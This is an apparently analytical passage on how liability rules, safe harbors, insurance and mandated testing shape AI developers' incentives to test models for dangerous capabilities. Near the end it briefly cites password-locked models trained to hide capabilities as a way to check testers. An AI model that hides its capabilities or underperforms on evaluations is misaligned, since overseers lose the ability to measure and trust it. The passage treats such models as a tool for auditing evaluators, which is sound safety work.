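American chemical law has long combined a duty to report dangers with weak powers to require tests. Under a 1976 statute, a company that obtains information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk must promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Until Congress changed the law in 2016, the agency could generally order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. In 1998 the EPA looked at the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities, about 3,000 in all, and found no basic toxicity data for 43% of them and a full set for only 7%.

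The model predicts this gap, but the gap doesn't show that the duty to report caused it. Tests cost money and the law rarely required them, so companies might have tested just as little without the duty. Some companies did test and hid the results. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered capped fines to companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported, and it received more than 10,000. The offer was a partial safe harbor, though it applied to tests companies had already run.

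Drug companies have less opportunity to stay ignorant, because they can't sell a new drug without trials. But they often didn't test their drugs in children, even though doctors prescribed them to children anyway. In 1997, Congress offered companies six extra months of protection from competition if they ran pediatric studies that the FDA requested, and companies then studied more than a hundred drugs. This is good evidence that rewards increase testing, but little evidence about whether a duty to report reduces it.

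Environmental enforcement gives some idea of when a safe harbor works. Since 1995 the EPA has waived much of the fine for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Similarly, a safe harbor in the possession example has little effect when a developer who doesn't test expects to pay only 2.

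People sometimes avoid free information even when knowing carries no legal penalty. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants didn't know which choice was better for the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% didn't click. An AI company has more at stake than a few dollars, but its managers may be just as willing to avoid unwelcome information.

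### Bankruptcy, insurance and reasons to test anyway

The worked example assumes that the developer can pay for any harm it causes. A company worth 200 can lose no more than 200, so even under strict liability for harm it expects to pay only 0.05 × 200 = 10 if it doesn't test. It would need to be worth more than 280 for liability alone to make testing worthwhile. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a harm large enough to bankrupt its developer weakens the incentive to take care in the same way. The largest AI companies could pay 1,000 million dollars, but an attack that killed thousands of people could cost far more.

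Victims may also fail to trace the harm to the developer. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. If victims can trace only a fifth of the harm, a developer that skips testing again expects to pay 10, so it doesn't test. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by five, but only if they had a reasonable estimate of how often developers escape liability.

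Insurance can weaken the incentive to test. Under strict liability, an insured developer that doesn't test can pay a fair premium of 50 and nothing more. If it tests, it will probably pay 10 but may have to pay 90. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a sufficiently cautious company may prefer the certain premium, even though in this example that costs 36 more on average. They also show that a better policy can remove the uncertainty. Here, an insurer could charge 4 and agree to pay for the safeguards if the test finds the capability, so that the developer pays 14 either way. Their analysis doesn't cover penalties that nobody can insure against, such as prison.

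Real tests also miss some capabilities. If this test missed the capability half the time, testing under strict liability would cost 10 + 0.05 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 37. The developer would still test, and it would pay up to 23 more for a test that missed nothing. Under a due-diligence defense, the developer would have little reason to improve on whatever test a court would accept.

A developer may have commercial reasons to test under any of these rules. A model that can find security flaws can also help customers fix them, so a developer may want to measure and advertise that ability. If a test added 15 in profit, the developer would run it even under the knowledge rule. A developer has much less commercial reason to test whether an office assistant can help someone make a nerve agent. A company that cares about its reputation may test to avoid an embarrassing discovery after release,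 although a damaging internal report can embarrass it too.

### Strict liability or negligence for AI developers

Legal scholars disagree about which civil rule suits AI developers, partly for reasons unrelated to testing. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues for strict liability because even careful people impose some risk on others. A careful driver may still hit a pedestrian, and a negligence rule doesn't make him consider that risk when he decides whether to drive. Under a negligence rule or a due-diligence defense, a careful developer can likewise ignore the danger that remains.

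Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that carries strict liability and includes storing explosives in a city. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts rarely add to the category. Courts also usually decline to apply the category once a dangerous object has left its maker's control, which could protect a developer that has published its model's weights.

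Weil also proposes punitive damages to account for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a release creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is $1 million of expected harm, and a 1% chance of a much smaller accident of the same kind. If the smaller accident happens, a court could add $100 million to the damages, so that the developer's expected payment includes the $1 million. But the court must estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The developer's own tests may be the best evidence, which gives it another reason not to run them.

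Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defense of negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people who don't pay the developer. Suppose a carefully built model brings society benefits of 500 and causes harm of 150, but its developer earns only 100. Strict liability would keep the model off the market, while negligence would allow it. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for all the harm their models cause, though it would matter less if governments paid for some of the wider benefits.

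Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, prefers negligence because it makes courts examine how people built and tested a system. A developer couldn't plead ignorance of a common technique, but it wouldn't have to use research that was not yet established. He also doubts a main benefit of strict liability, that it makes the party with better information use it. If developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability just penalizes them. In the worked example they do know how, because they can run a test for 10. But if no existing method could reveal the capability, a strictly liable developer could only accept the expected cost of 50, pay 80 for safeguards it probably didn't need, or abandon the model.

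Choi suggests that, because practices are changing quickly, courts might judge developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors. This seems a weak standard for testing. If hardly any developer tests for a capability, a developer that skips the test meets the standard, unless a court considers the custom obviously unacceptable. Under the ordinary reasonableness standard, a court can find the whole industry careless.

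Custom may also improve slowly because research on testing helps competitors. Suppose a new way to elicit a capability costs 100 to develop and would save each of ten developers 36. It would save the group 360, but no single developer would pay 100 to save 36. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that tort cases can produce useful public information about how to avoid accidents.

Negligence law creates a similar problem because it usually doesn't hold people liable for harm that nobody could foresee. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't predict harmful AI behavior by instinct, and that the developers who could learn to predict it have the least incentive to do so. If developers can call a harm unforeseeable because they never tested for it, they have the same reason to avoid testing as they do under a knowledge rule.

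Choi is less worried, because a developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm. Releasing a volatile system without proper controls can be careless even if nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that public warnings from experts and AI companies make serious misuse easier to foresee, but they expect courts to disagree because foreseeability is a flexible idea. Rane would have courts presume that AI behavior is unusually unpredictable and let developers answer such presumptions with published analyses and independent tests, so a developer would need test results to defend itself.

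Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, the victim's case should reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. A developer would then gain less from having no test records. He still expects tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he doesn't think any change to the liability rules can fully solve the problem. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate properly.

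### Requiring the test

A legislature can also directly punish the failure to test. If inspectors check one developer in five, a fine for not testing has to exceed only 14 ÷ 0.2 = 70 to make testing the less expensive choice, compared with 1,400 for the possession penalty. The fine can be twenty times smaller because it applies to every developer that skips the test, including the 95% whose models are harmless. The law would still need a safe harbor for developers that report a bad result, or else a larger fine.

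The developer's easiest response is to run a poor test. A token test that costs 1 and never finds anything would save the developer 13 compared with an honest one. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if regulators could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

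A law that named a particular hacking test would leave similar gaps, and developers would have little legal reason to run any others. Inspectors could instead check whether the developer's testers can uncover the hidden capabilities of a password-locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues trained. They could also have outside experts run the test, which would make a token effort less likely but would give more people access to a model that might be dangerous.
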